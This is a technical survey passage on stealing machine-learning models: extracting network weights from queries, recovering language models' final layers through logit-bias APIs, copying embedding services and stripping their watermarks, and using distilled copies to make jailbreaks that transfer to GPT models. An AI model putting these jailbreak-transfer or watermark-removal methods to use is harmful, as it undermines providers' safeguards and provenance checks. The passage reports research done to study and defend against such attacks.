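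Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, removed both limits. An attacker can always find the boundary where the label flips from, say, "dog" to "car". That boundary is flat within each linear region and bends where it crosses a neuron's critical points. The attacker follows the boundary to find these bends and uses them in place of kinks in the output. To determine a neuron's sign, the attacker moves away from a bend on both sides and notes how soon a deeper neuron switches. This tends to happen sooner on the side where the target neuron is on, and a vote over many repetitions gives a reliable answer.

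They demonstrated this on an image classifier with 935,370 parameters and four hidden layers. Recovering the signatures took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, and recovering the signs took another 8.5. These times leave out the step that groups the bends by neuron, which would have taken weeks as implemented. The researchers also computed some slopes directly from the network instead of through queries, and assumed for each layer that they knew all earlier layers perfectly. They tested every component on a fairly large network, but did not extract the network from start to finish as an outsider would have to.

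Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found a more basic problem. Some neurons in trained networks are on for practically every input. They never bend the decision boundary, so the attacker can't recover their weights, and leaving them out spoils the extraction of later layers. Waiting for such a neuron to switch off takes exponentially more queries as the network gets deeper. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had found no always-on neurons in their own trained networks, so their frequency seems to vary. Ito and colleagues instead infer the neuron's effect from bends caused by the next layer. The resulting copy matches the original as long as the neuron stays on.

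*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) replaces the grouping step with a faster test that speeds up extraction by several orders of magnitude. It also attacks LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) addresses the complete label-only attack.

The table gives the main results for fully connected ReLU networks. For Liu and colleagues' results, the parameter counts are calculated from the layer sizes, and the query counts and times are totals for recovering signatures and signs.

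| Attack | Parameters | Hidden layers | Output | Queries | Computing time | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues (2020) | 100,480 | 1 | Raw scores | 3 million | Under 1 hour | Complete |
| Carlini and colleagues (2020) | 1,110 | 3 | Raw scores | 230,000 | Not given | Complete |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | 1.2 million | 8 | Raw scores | Not given | 32 minutes, 256 cores | Signs only |
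| Foerster and colleagues | 16,721 | 2 | Raw scores | Not given | 98 minutes | Complete |
| Liu and colleagues, MNIST | 6,800 | 8 | Raw scores | 300 million | 1.8 hours | Exact on 75% of inputs |
| Liu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 25,000 | 8 | Raw scores | 930 million | 19.5 hours | Exact on 73% of inputs |
| Carlini and colleagues (2024) | 935,370 | 4 | Labels | Not given | 24.5 hours, 256 cores | Layers tested separately, grouping time excluded |

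### Other activation functions and parts of transformers

The original attack needs sharp kinks, but not necessarily ReLUs. A PReLU multiplies negative inputs by a learned factor instead of replacing them with zero, and *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) recovers such networks from raw outputs, all the probabilities, or only the highest few probabilities. Recovering them from labels alone was still an open problem. Two papers from September 2026 drop the assumption that the attacker knows the network's layout: *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and, for convolutional networks, *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026).

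Transformers, the networks behind current language models, mostly use smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU, which have no kinks at all. They do share the ReLU's mirror-image property: for both, $\sigma(z)-\sigma(-z)=z$. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) makes use of this to attack a common transformer component in which each unit multiplies an activated value by a second, linear one:

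$$h(x)=\sigma(g\cdot x)\,(v\cdot x)$$

If the attacker queries both $x$ and $-x$ and adds the results, the smooth function drops out:

$$h(x)+h(-x)=(g\cdot x)(v\cdot x)$$

The sum of the results depends on the sign of $g$, but their difference is the same for $g$ and $-g$, so the attacker can study the weights and their signs separately. The attacker must feed vectors directly into the block and read its output vectors, which a model's API doesn't allow. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (2026) also targets these smooth components.

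Similar work exists for attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) analyses how to recover its weights in a simplified setting that the paper says has no immediate implications for real systems. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) studies the version used in real transformers, which has several attention units side by side.

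### Why production language models are still out of range

All the complete attacks in the table rely on 64-bit arithmetic. The small input changes in Foerster and colleagues' experiments typically changed the output by about one part in a billion. Language models usually run in 16-bit or coarser arithmetic, which keeps only about three significant digits, so rounding would erase a change that small.

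Depth makes this worse, because errors in one layer carry over into the next, and it also raises the number of queries. The one-layer network in the table took 30 queries per parameter, and the eight-layer MNIST network took about 44,000 per parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters would need 3 trillion queries even at the lower rate. It would also have dozens of layers, each thousands of neurons wide, with attention and connections that skip layers. The attacks are designed for fully connected networks, which have neither of these features.

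The interface is another barrier, because an attacker looking for a kink has to change the input by tiny amounts in any direction. Liu and colleagues search a box of inputs that includes negative pixel values, which no photograph contains. A language model's API accepts only whole tokens, so an attacker can't send an input halfway between "cat" and "dog".

A language model usually returns sampled text, which can differ each time for the same prompt. Even the label-only attacks assume that an input always gets the same label, since otherwise the attacker can't tell where the decision boundary is. Many of these obstacles don't apply to a language model's final layer, because its output is a linear function of the vector it receives. Researchers have recovered this layer from production models by a different method.

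## Experiments on services that return probabilities or embeddings

A language model computes its logits in a single last step. Everything before that step turns the prompt $p$ into a hidden vector $g(p)$ of $h$ numbers. The final layer multiplies this vector by a matrix $W$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z = W\,g(p)$$

The number $h$ is the model's hidden dimension, or width, and it is much smaller than the vocabulary. The LLaMA models have hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. A full list of logits therefore contains only a few thousand independent numbers. In 2024 two research groups used this fact to measure models whose size OpenAI had kept secret.

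### Six logits from two numbers

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of six tokens and a hidden dimension of 2. A customer sends three prompts and sees every logit. The hidden vectors, which the customer can't see, are (1, 1) for prompt A, (1, −1) for B and (3, 1) for C.

| Token | Row of W (secret) | Logit, prompt A | Logit, prompt B | Logit, prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 6 |
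| sofa | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| rug | (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| moon | (0, 2) | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| star | (−1, 2) | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| sky | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Column C is twice column A plus column B. Any other prompt would also give a mixture of A and B, because the hidden vector has only two numbers. The model's logits therefore always lie in the same plane within the six-dimensional space of possible logits.

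Once the customer has columns A and B, they can use two logits from a new prompt to work out the other four. If "mat" scores 6 and "moon" scores 2, the mixture must be 2A + B, so "sofa" scores 4.

### Finding the dimension and the layer

Nobody can spot the pattern by eye in a real model, so the standard tool is singular value decomposition (SVD). It splits a table of numbers into independent directions and gives each one a singular value, which measures how much of the table lies along that direction. For the three columns above, the singular values are 11.5, 4.7 and 0. Two of them are above zero, so the hidden dimension is 2, and a hundred more prompts would add only singular values of zero.

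In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) first tried the method on open models, where they could check the hidden dimension it gave. Rounding errors turn singular values that should be zero into small positive numbers, so they looked for the largest ratio between one singular value and the next. With Pythia-1.4B, whose hidden dimension is 2,048, fewer than 2,048 prompts did not reveal the dimension, because every new answer still added a new direction. With more prompts, the number of large singular values stopped growing.

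The estimate was within 1 of the true dimension for five of six models, including LLaMA 65B, whose true dimension is 8,192. For GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 instead of 768. Carlini and colleagues examined that model and found that it uses only 757 directions at its default precision.

The same calculation recovers the layer itself, up to a limit that the toy model also shows. Columns A and B already form a 6-by-2 table that can do the job of $W$, except that "mat" has the row (2, 2) where the true row is (2, 0). In general, if $Q$ is the table with one column of logits per prompt, SVD gives

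$$Q = U\Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad U\Sigma = W\,G$$

where $G$ is an unknown $h \times h$ matrix. More queries don't help to find $G$. A model could have transformed hidden vectors and a last layer that undoes the transformation, and its answers would be identical. This is a larger version of the rescaling that hides a ReLU neuron's true weights. For a model with 4,096 dimensions and 32,000 tokens, $W$ has 131 million entries and $G$ has 17 million.

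Most language models normalise the hidden vector just before the last layer, and Carlini and colleagues found that this roughly halves the number of unknowns in $G$. But the computing time for this refinement grows with the sixth power of $h$, and they demonstrated it only on a model with 14 million parameters.

### Rebuilding the logits from five log probabilities

No production API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned a full list of logits. OpenAI's returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers add a bias of up to 100 to the logits of up to 300 chosen tokens, which is useful for banning words or forcing a format. Together, these two options were enough to recover the full list of logits.

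The attacker picks the most likely token as a reference $R$ and adds a large bias $B$ to some other token $i$, which pushes $i$ into the top five. The API then returns log probabilities $y$ for both tokens. Both contain the same normalising term, so it cancels:

$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

In the earlier "The cat sat on the" example, "mat" has a logit of 6 and "moon" has a logit of 0. With a bias of 10 on "moon", the API returns log probabilities of about −0.02 for "moon" and −4.02 for "mat". Subtracting the second from the first gives 4, and subtracting the bias gives −6, which is the logit of "moon" minus the logit of "mat".

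Since the reference token takes one of the five places, each query reveals four new logits. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 queries per prompt, and the attacker needs more than $h$ prompts. Finding only the dimension takes fewer queries, because logits for any subset of more than $h$ tokens are enough. Carlini and colleagues also saved queries by forcing the model to repeat one token, so that a single request returned log probabilities at several positions.

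The paper also describes attacks on more restrictive APIs. If the API returns no log probabilities but still accepts a bias, the attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token. The bias needed equals the gap between the token's logit and the highest logit. A binary search for one token at a time takes about ten queries per logit. The best version tests many tokens at once, takes 3.7 queries per logit, and recovers 18 bits of precision. The attack with log probabilities takes a quarter of a query per logit and recovers 23 bits.

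### The attack on OpenAI's models

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to attack five models that were available on January 1, 2024.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
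| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was still in use. The researchers extracted the full layer from ada and babbage, with an error below 0.0007 against the true weights after allowing for $G$. They didn't extract it from the other three models, to protect the weights, so the costs for those models are extrapolations. They deleted the data afterwards.

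Few results on commercial models are this reliable, because the company knew the right answer and checked the attackers' answer against it. The attack was also the first to extract precise information about a deployed transformer's parameters. The singular values also revealed how the models normalise the hidden vector. Two common methods, LayerNorm and RMSNorm, leave slightly different traces, and those of ada and babbage matched LayerNorm.

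Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same weakness. In February 2024 they queried a later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and collected nearly 6,000 full sets of next-token probabilities. OpenAI's API complicated this by giving slightly different answers to identical requests, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. Finlayson and colleagues left the top two tokens unbiased and used the gap between them to identify which version of the answer they had received.

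The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. Finlayson and colleagues nevertheless estimated the hidden dimension at 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and because corrupted answers can only make the dimension look larger. About 500 corrupted answers would explain the difference. They also inferred that GPT-3.5 Turbo probably used around 7 billion parameters for each token, since most known transformers of this width have about that many.

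The upper limit of about 4,650 was measured, but 4,096 is a guess. A power of two is not an especially safe guess, since babbage-002 has 1,536 dimensions and two of the four LLaMA widths, 5,120 and 6,656, aren't powers of two either. The parameter count is a further guess that depends on the first. Carlini and colleagues withheld their figures, so those can't be used to settle the question publicly.

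### How the providers responded

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before they published, and both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs. OpenAI stopped the bias from affecting the log probabilities it returns. A customer can still use the bias to make "moon" appear in the answer, but the API reports the top tokens as they would have been without it.

A provider could also remove the bias setting altogether, which would stop the attack, but some customers use it to control what the model writes. Adding noise to the logits is another option, though it makes them less useful. A provider could also mislead the attacker by adding fake dimensions filled with random numbers too small to affect the text. Carlini and colleagues did this to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide. Storing the weights at lower precision doesn't help, because the attack on a LLaMA model with 7 billion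 parameters worked just as well at 8 and 4 bits as at 16.

Finlayson and colleagues thought the providers had little reason to change anything. In their view, customers gain more from this access than providers lose. If the logits change but the subspace they lie in stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If the subspace moves too, it has probably retrained the whole model. A customer could therefore catch an unannounced update. (The subspace can also serve as a signature that identifies a model.)

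### What the main APIs return in 2026

OpenAI still lists both settings in its API reference but warns that support differs between models. For its newest models, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the log-probability and temperature settings from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so they never return log probabilities. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

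Developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and got log probabilities from all three with reasoning off. Requests for two or more alternatives per position often produced a server error.

Google used to promote log probabilities, and its guide *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* shows how to print them along with alternative tokens. Google later removed the feature from the Gemini 3 models. This apparently happened after launch, since a developer wrote in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that it had worked until that day. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a user asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug, and a reply confirmed that it was intentional. Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned log probabilities at that time.

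According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the company's version of OpenAI's interface ignores the bias and log-probability settings. Claude 4.7 and later models also reject any temperature below 1, so customers can't make them always choose the most likely token.

The cheap attack of 2024 therefore no longer works on these services. An attacker can't replace it by using unbiased log probabilities, because OpenAI's API offers at most 20 per position. Each new prompt adds thousands of unknowns, one for each of the $h$ numbers in its hidden vector, but the answer supplies at most 20 equations, so the shortfall grows with every query.

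An attacker might get around this by using a bias to force a rare token into the answer, then reading its unbiased log probability. However, a user in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* writes that OpenAI masks the probability of any token outside the top 20, which would block this method.

The binary search without log probabilities remains possible in principle, but it would need a model that accepts a bias and reliably outputs its most likely token. OpenAI doesn't specify which of its current models accept a bias. Reasoning models are poor targets even if they accept one, because the hidden trace can differ between requests, so the first visible token may not follow the same text each time.

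### What one layer is worth to a competitor

The last layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 131 million parameters, about 2% of the total. It can't generate text without the rest of the network, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer before it. They found no immediate practical consequences of knowing the last layer. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that knowing the hidden dimension wouldn't help a competitor improve its own model.

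The width gives a rough idea of the model's size and running costs, which might interest a competitor. The logits themselves could be more valuable than the layer, since a student can train on them as soft labels. Once an attacker knew the subspace, a few thousand logits determined the rest. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that this cut the queries needed for one full set of probabilities from 20,000 or more to about 800. Even so, soft labels for a million token positions would have taken 800 million queries. A competitor could get the same million tokens as plain text with far fewer queries by asking for long answers.

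### Why embeddings make a good training signal

An embedding service returns vectors from inside the network, which a language-model API does not. A copier can therefore start training on them immediately, without reconstructing them.

The label from a ten-class image classifier carries at most 3.3 bits of information. An embedding of 1,000 numbers at 16 bits each can hold up to 16,000 bits. It holds less in practice because the numbers depend on each other, but it still contains a lot of information about the input. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Vec2Text, a method from 2023 that reconstructs a text from its embedding. Vec2Text starts with a guess, then repeatedly embeds the guess through the same API, compares the two embeddings and corrects the text.

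For a copier, this means that every query supplies about a thousand training targets instead of one. Two photographs of dogs get the same label from a classifier, but their embeddings also reflect how much the dogs and the backgrounds resemble each other. The simplest attack collects the original encoder's vectors $E(x_i)$ for $N$ inputs and trains a copy $\hat E$ to reduce the distance:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert \hat E(x_i) - E(x_i)\big\rVert^2$$

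The inputs need no labels, so any large collection of images or text will do.

A copy's embeddings can be close to the original's and still fail to distinguish between different inputs. Suppose the original model returns the vector (1, 0) for a cat picture and (0.8, 0.6) for a dog picture, while the copy returns (0.95, 0.32) for both. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, is a high 0.95 between the copy's vector and each of the original's, even though the copy's output can't be used to tell the two pictures apart.

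A contrastive loss exposes this. It asks how well the copy's vector for the cat picks out the original's cat vector from among the others:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the copy's vector for input $i$ and the original's vector for input $j$, and $\tau$ is a temperature. The lazy copy has a loss of 0.69, the same as guessing at random between the two animals. With $\tau = 0.1$, a perfect copy's average loss would be 0.13.

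### Copies of image and text encoders

In *StolenEncoder*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022) attacked image encoders by training copies to match the vectors the encoders returned. Their targets included a Google encoder, OpenAI's CLIP and Clarifai's paid embedding service. To save queries, they assumed that an encoder gives nearly the same vector to a picture and to a cropped or recoloured version of it. The copier can then train on many versions of a picture but query only one. Classifiers built on the copies were about as accurate as those built on the originals, and copying took far less data and computation than training an encoder from scratch. Three defences that altered the returned vectors didn't stop the attack.

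Sha, He and colleagues (2023) introduced a contrastive attack in *Can't Steal? Cont-Steal!* and found that it produced better copies than matching vectors one by one. They also found that encoders were easier to steal than the classifiers built on top of them.

*On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar conclusion about encoders that learn without labels. Training a copy directly on the returned vectors took few queries, and existing defences for classifiers worked poorly on these encoders. In 2023, Dziedzic and others extended the work to sentence encoders, using one-fortieth as many queries as the original model had training examples. According to *Embedding Inference Attack*, their attacker sees only the vectors, but the API may also disclose the type of network, which helps in choosing a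 starting point for the copy.

*Can't Hide Behind the API* by Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) is the clearest commercial case. They bought embeddings from OpenAI and Cohere, which sell them for use in search, and trained local models to imitate them. The attack cost around $200. According to *Embedding Inference Attack*, the BERT-based copies kept most of the originals' retrieval performance.

The $200 does not include the cost of originally training BERT, which is a freely available language model. Tamber and colleagues also had unrestricted access to the APIs. This gives a provider little protection, since any copier can download BERT and a $200 bill looks like ordinary use. Unlike a recovered last layer, which is no use on its own, a copied encoder can replace the paid service.

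### Watermarks in embeddings

Providers that can't prevent copying may still want to prove it. A watermark for embeddings slightly alters the returned vectors according to a secret rule. *RegionMarker* (2025) explains that a copy trained on those vectors also learns the rule. The provider can then test a suspect service for it.

Peng, Yi and colleagues (2023) proposed EmbMarker in *Are You Copying My Model?*. The provider chooses a secret set of moderately common trigger words and a secret target vector $t$. If a text contains $n$ trigger words, the API mixes its embedding $e$ with the target:

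$$e' = \frac{(1-q)\,e + q\,t}{\lVert (1-q)\,e + q\,t\rVert}, \qquad q = \min\left(\frac{n}{m},\,1\right)$$

With $m = 4$, one trigger word gives $q = 0.25$. If the original embedding was at right angles to the target, the altered embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the original, so a customer's search results barely change. Four trigger words replace the embedding with the target, but few real texts contain that many. To test a suspect model, the provider sends it texts full of trigger words and ordinary texts, then uses a statistical test to check whether the embeddings of the trigger texts are closer to $t$.

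The weakness is that all the altered vectors lean in the same direction. *WARDEN* (Shetty, Teng and colleagues, 2024) showed how a copier can find it. The copier compares the purchased embeddings with those of an unrelated public model and picks out pairs of texts that are similar only in the provider's model, which probably contain trigger words. The copier then finds the directions their vectors share and subtracts them from every purchased embedding before training. To counter this, *WARDEN* proposes using several secret targets, which are harder to find and remove.

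Later in 2024, Shetty and others showed in *WET* that a copier can weaken a watermark based on trigger words by paraphrasing each text several times, embedding all the versions and averaging the results. Most paraphrases lose the trigger words but keep the meaning. The paper's own watermark doesn't use triggers and instead applies a secret linear transformation to every embedding.

Newer schemes tie the watermark to a text's meaning so that it survives rewording. *RegionMarker* alters embeddings that fall in secret regions of the vector space. *From Essence to Defense* (2025) and *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* (2026) also base the watermark on an embedding's meaning or position instead of a list of words.

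A copier can also hide where the finished copy came from by rotating every vector it outputs by the same angle, which leaves the similarities between them unchanged. After a 90-degree rotation, the cat and dog vectors become (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), and their similarity is still 0.8. Search works as before, but the vectors no longer point towards the provider's secret target. The rotation is a matrix the provider doesn't know, like the unknown matrix that kept the attacker from learning the true weights in the attack on language models.

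A provider can get around a rotation by using the embedding of a secret text as its target and sending the same text to the suspect service to embed. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (2025) proposes a test meant to work even if the vectors have been rotated, rescaled or shifted.

All of these tests require the provider to query the suspect's model. The provider can do this if the copier sells a competing embedding service, the case *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* considers. But if a company uses a copied encoder only inside its own search engine, outsiders may see just the search results, and the provider then has no vectors to test.

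## Experiments that use a copied model to attack the original

Someone may copy a model to fool the original rather than compete with it, as when a spammer tests messages on a copy of a spam filter. This works because many models make mistakes on slightly altered inputs, and an input that fools one model often fools another.

### Adversarial examples and why they transfer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that barely visible changes to photographs made an image classifier label a whole set of them "ostrich". They called the altered images adversarial examples.

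Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to many small changes adding up. Suppose a linear classifier gives each of an image's 784 pixels a weight of either 0.05 or −0.05. An attacker who knows the weights changes every pixel by 0.1, up or down, whichever lowers the weighted total of the pixels. Each change lowers the total by 0.005, and together they lower it by 3.92. If the total started at 2, the probability of the right answer falls from 88% to 13%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.14.

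For a neural network, the attacker needs the gradient, which measures how fast the loss $J$ rises as each pixel $x_i$ rises. Goodfellow and colleagues move every pixel by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss for the correct label $y$:

$$x^{*} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

A change to an input that fools one model can also fool a second if it points roughly along the second model's gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this is common because models trained for the same task learn similar weights. When a deep network and a much simpler classifier both misread an altered image of a digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

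Adversarial examples transferred unevenly between models even in early experiments. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for each of six digit classifiers and tried them on the other five, which misread between 2% and 87% of them, depending on the pair. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues found that two models share a significant fraction of the directions that fool them, but they also constructed cases in which no adversarial examples transfer.

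Computing a model's gradients requires its parameters, which an API doesn't reveal. An attacker who has a copy of the model can use the copy's gradients instead. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines a transfer attack as one prepared without querying the target. Making the copy does require queries, but they can be ordinary inputs. After that, all the failed attempts happen on the attacker's own computer, and the provider sees only the finished attack.

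### Attacks on MetaMind, Amazon and Google

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that an attacker could use a copied model to attack the original with very little data and only the labels the service returned. Their first target was a MetaMind-hosted digit classifier that misread about 5% of ordinary digits.

The researchers began with 100 digits that they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. MetaMind's model, the target, labelled the digits, and the researchers trained a surrogate on the results. They then used the surrogate's gradients to make a new version of each image, shifted in the direction in which the surrogate's answer changed fastest. Images shifted this way provide more information about where the target switches from one label to another. Images of random noise were not useful for training the surrogate. The target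 labelled the new images, and the researchers retrained the surrogate and repeated the process. Each round doubled the data, so six rounds turned 100 images into 6,400.

The resulting surrogate classified only 67% of digits correctly, but MetaMind's model misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples made with it. A surrogate that started from 150 standard test images reached 81% accuracy, and the target misclassified 84.24% of its adversarial examples. These attacks changed pixels by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The changes are easy to see, but people can still read the digits. In a second experiment, on traffic signs, attacks made with a 60% accurate surrogate transferred at least as well as those made with 71% accurate surrogates.

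Papernot and colleagues repeated the attack on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using a logistic regression and a neural network as surrogates. The table shows how often each service misclassified the altered digits.

| Queries | Surrogate | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Logistic regression | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| 800 | Neural network | 87.44% | 84.50% |
| 2,000, more selective | Logistic regression | 95.83% | 97.72% |
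| 2,000, more selective | Neural network | 95.68% | 91.57% |
| 6,400 | Logistic regression | 96.43% | 92.05% |
| 6,400 | Neural network | 96.78% | 97.17% |

Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was also a logistic regression, which helps explain why such a simple surrogate did well. But the surrogate can be a different kind of model from the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) found that adversarial examples also transfer between neural networks, decision trees and other types of classifier.

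The researchers attacked real services, but they had trained the target models in their own accounts, as in the earlier extraction tests on Amazon and BigML. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service was meant for training models on customers' own data, whereas Google trained Google Cloud Vision on large amounts of its own data. Handwritten digits are also an easy case, because anyone can download thousands of labelled examples and train a surrogate without querying the target. Papernot and colleagues' method matters more for tasks where labelled data is expensive.

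### When the copy is easier to attack than the original

The standard defence is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier this way against changes of 0.15, then attacked it with changes of 0.3. Examples computed from the classifier's own gradients fooled it 10% of the time, compared with 39% for examples from a surrogate.

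The surrogate did better because the training had mainly flattened the target's gradients around ordinary images. The weak spots remained, but the gradients no longer pointed to them. The surrogate had not had this training, so its gradients were still useful. Papernot and colleagues call such defences gradient masking. Training against changes of 0.3 worked much better and cut the surrogate's success rate to 1.3%, although changes of 0.4 still succeeded 10% of the time.

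### Attacks on commercial translation services

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, attacked models that companies themselves had trained. They copied the English–German systems of Google, Bing and Systran by training models on those systems' translations, then used the copies' gradients to choose which input words to change.

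One attack replaced about a tenth of an English sentence to change a chosen word in the translation to its opposite. Another turned a sentence into gibberish that the system still translated as if nothing had changed, so meaningless input could produce an offensive translation. The transfer rates include only attacks that had already worked on the copy.

| Service | Word flips: worked on copy | Transferred | Gibberish: worked on copy | Transferred |
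|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 22.0% | 88.0% | 17.5% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 12.0% | 90.5% | 14.5% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 23.0% | 91.0% | 11.0% |

Wallace and colleagues also looked for phrases that would disrupt any sentence. When they added one such phrase, Bing left out the phrase and everything after it in 76 of 100 cases.

They then found that an attacker could have some success without a copy, though having one helped substantially. They trained a model of the same design on the same English sentences, but with the public data set's German translations instead of Google's. Attacks prepared on this model transferred to Google 8.8% of the time, about half as often as attacks prepared on the copy. In a similar test on their own models, 38% of attacks transferred from a copy to its original, compared with 11.5% between two models trained on separate halves of a data set.

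### Does distilling a language model help an attacker?

Attacks on language models are usually jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer et al., 2025) recounts that in 2023 researchers developed jailbreaks on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and used them successfully against ChatGPT and Claude. Distilling a copy of the target is therefore worthwhile only if jailbreaks developed on the copy work better against the target than those developed on these free models.

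In *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring*, Mu, He and colleagues (2024) used copied models to attack two OpenAI models of the time. They trained a small Llama model on a target's answers to 20,000 questions, nearly all harmless, then used two existing search methods to develop jailbreaks on the copy.

| Target | Search method | Success with unmodified Llama | Success with distilled Llama |
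|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gradient-based | 0% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Evolutionary | 32% | 80% |
| GPT-4o mini | Gradient-based | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini | Evolutionary | 30% | 50% |

The 92% success rate is less impressive than it looks because it comes from 50 requests, with three attempts at each, and falls to 52% under a stricter way of judging the answers. The gradient-based attack had also failed on the unmodified Llama model, so there was no working attack to transfer. When Mu and colleagues trained Llama on what appear to be the data set's original answers instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo's, the success rate was already 50%. If those were the original answers, slightly less than half of the improvement came from copying the target.

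The choice of student model mattered even more. Four other local models, trained on the same 20,000 answers, produced jailbreaks that almost always worked on those models but never on GPT-3.5 Turbo. On a harder set of requests, distillation raised the evolutionary method's success rate against GPT-4o mini only from 3% to 5%.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran a larger test on open models. They tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 models and measured how similarly each pair of models represents ordinary text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they listed the 100 others that a model places closest to it internally. If $G$ and $G'$ are the two models' complete sets of such links, the similarity is

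$$m = \frac{|G\cap G'|}{|G\cup G'|}$$

No pair with high similarity had poor transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had good transfer. Angell and colleagues then used distillation to raise the similarity. In three experiments, they trained a student from one model family on the answers of a teacher from another to 52,000 harmless instructions, taking care to preserve the student's own refusals. The largest increase in similarity was from 0.28 to 0.42, so the models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to sharing 59.

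In all three experiments, jailbreaks that worked well on the student transferred better to the teacher after distillation than before. This held for both known jailbreaks and new ones prepared on the student. It is the best evidence that distillation helps such attacks on language models, because the experiments compare the same student before and after distillation. But Angell and colleagues did not compare the distilled student with the best open model available, as an attacker would. All their targets were also open models. Distilling within one family hardly changed the similarity, probably because those models were already so alike.

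A distilled copy can also mislead an attacker about what the original refuses. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes a student that learned a medical model's knowledge, but not its safeguards, from the model's answers, and attributes this to training data that contained no sign of the original's refusals. A jailbreak may work on such a student only because the student refuses very little.

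### Why some attacks don't transfer

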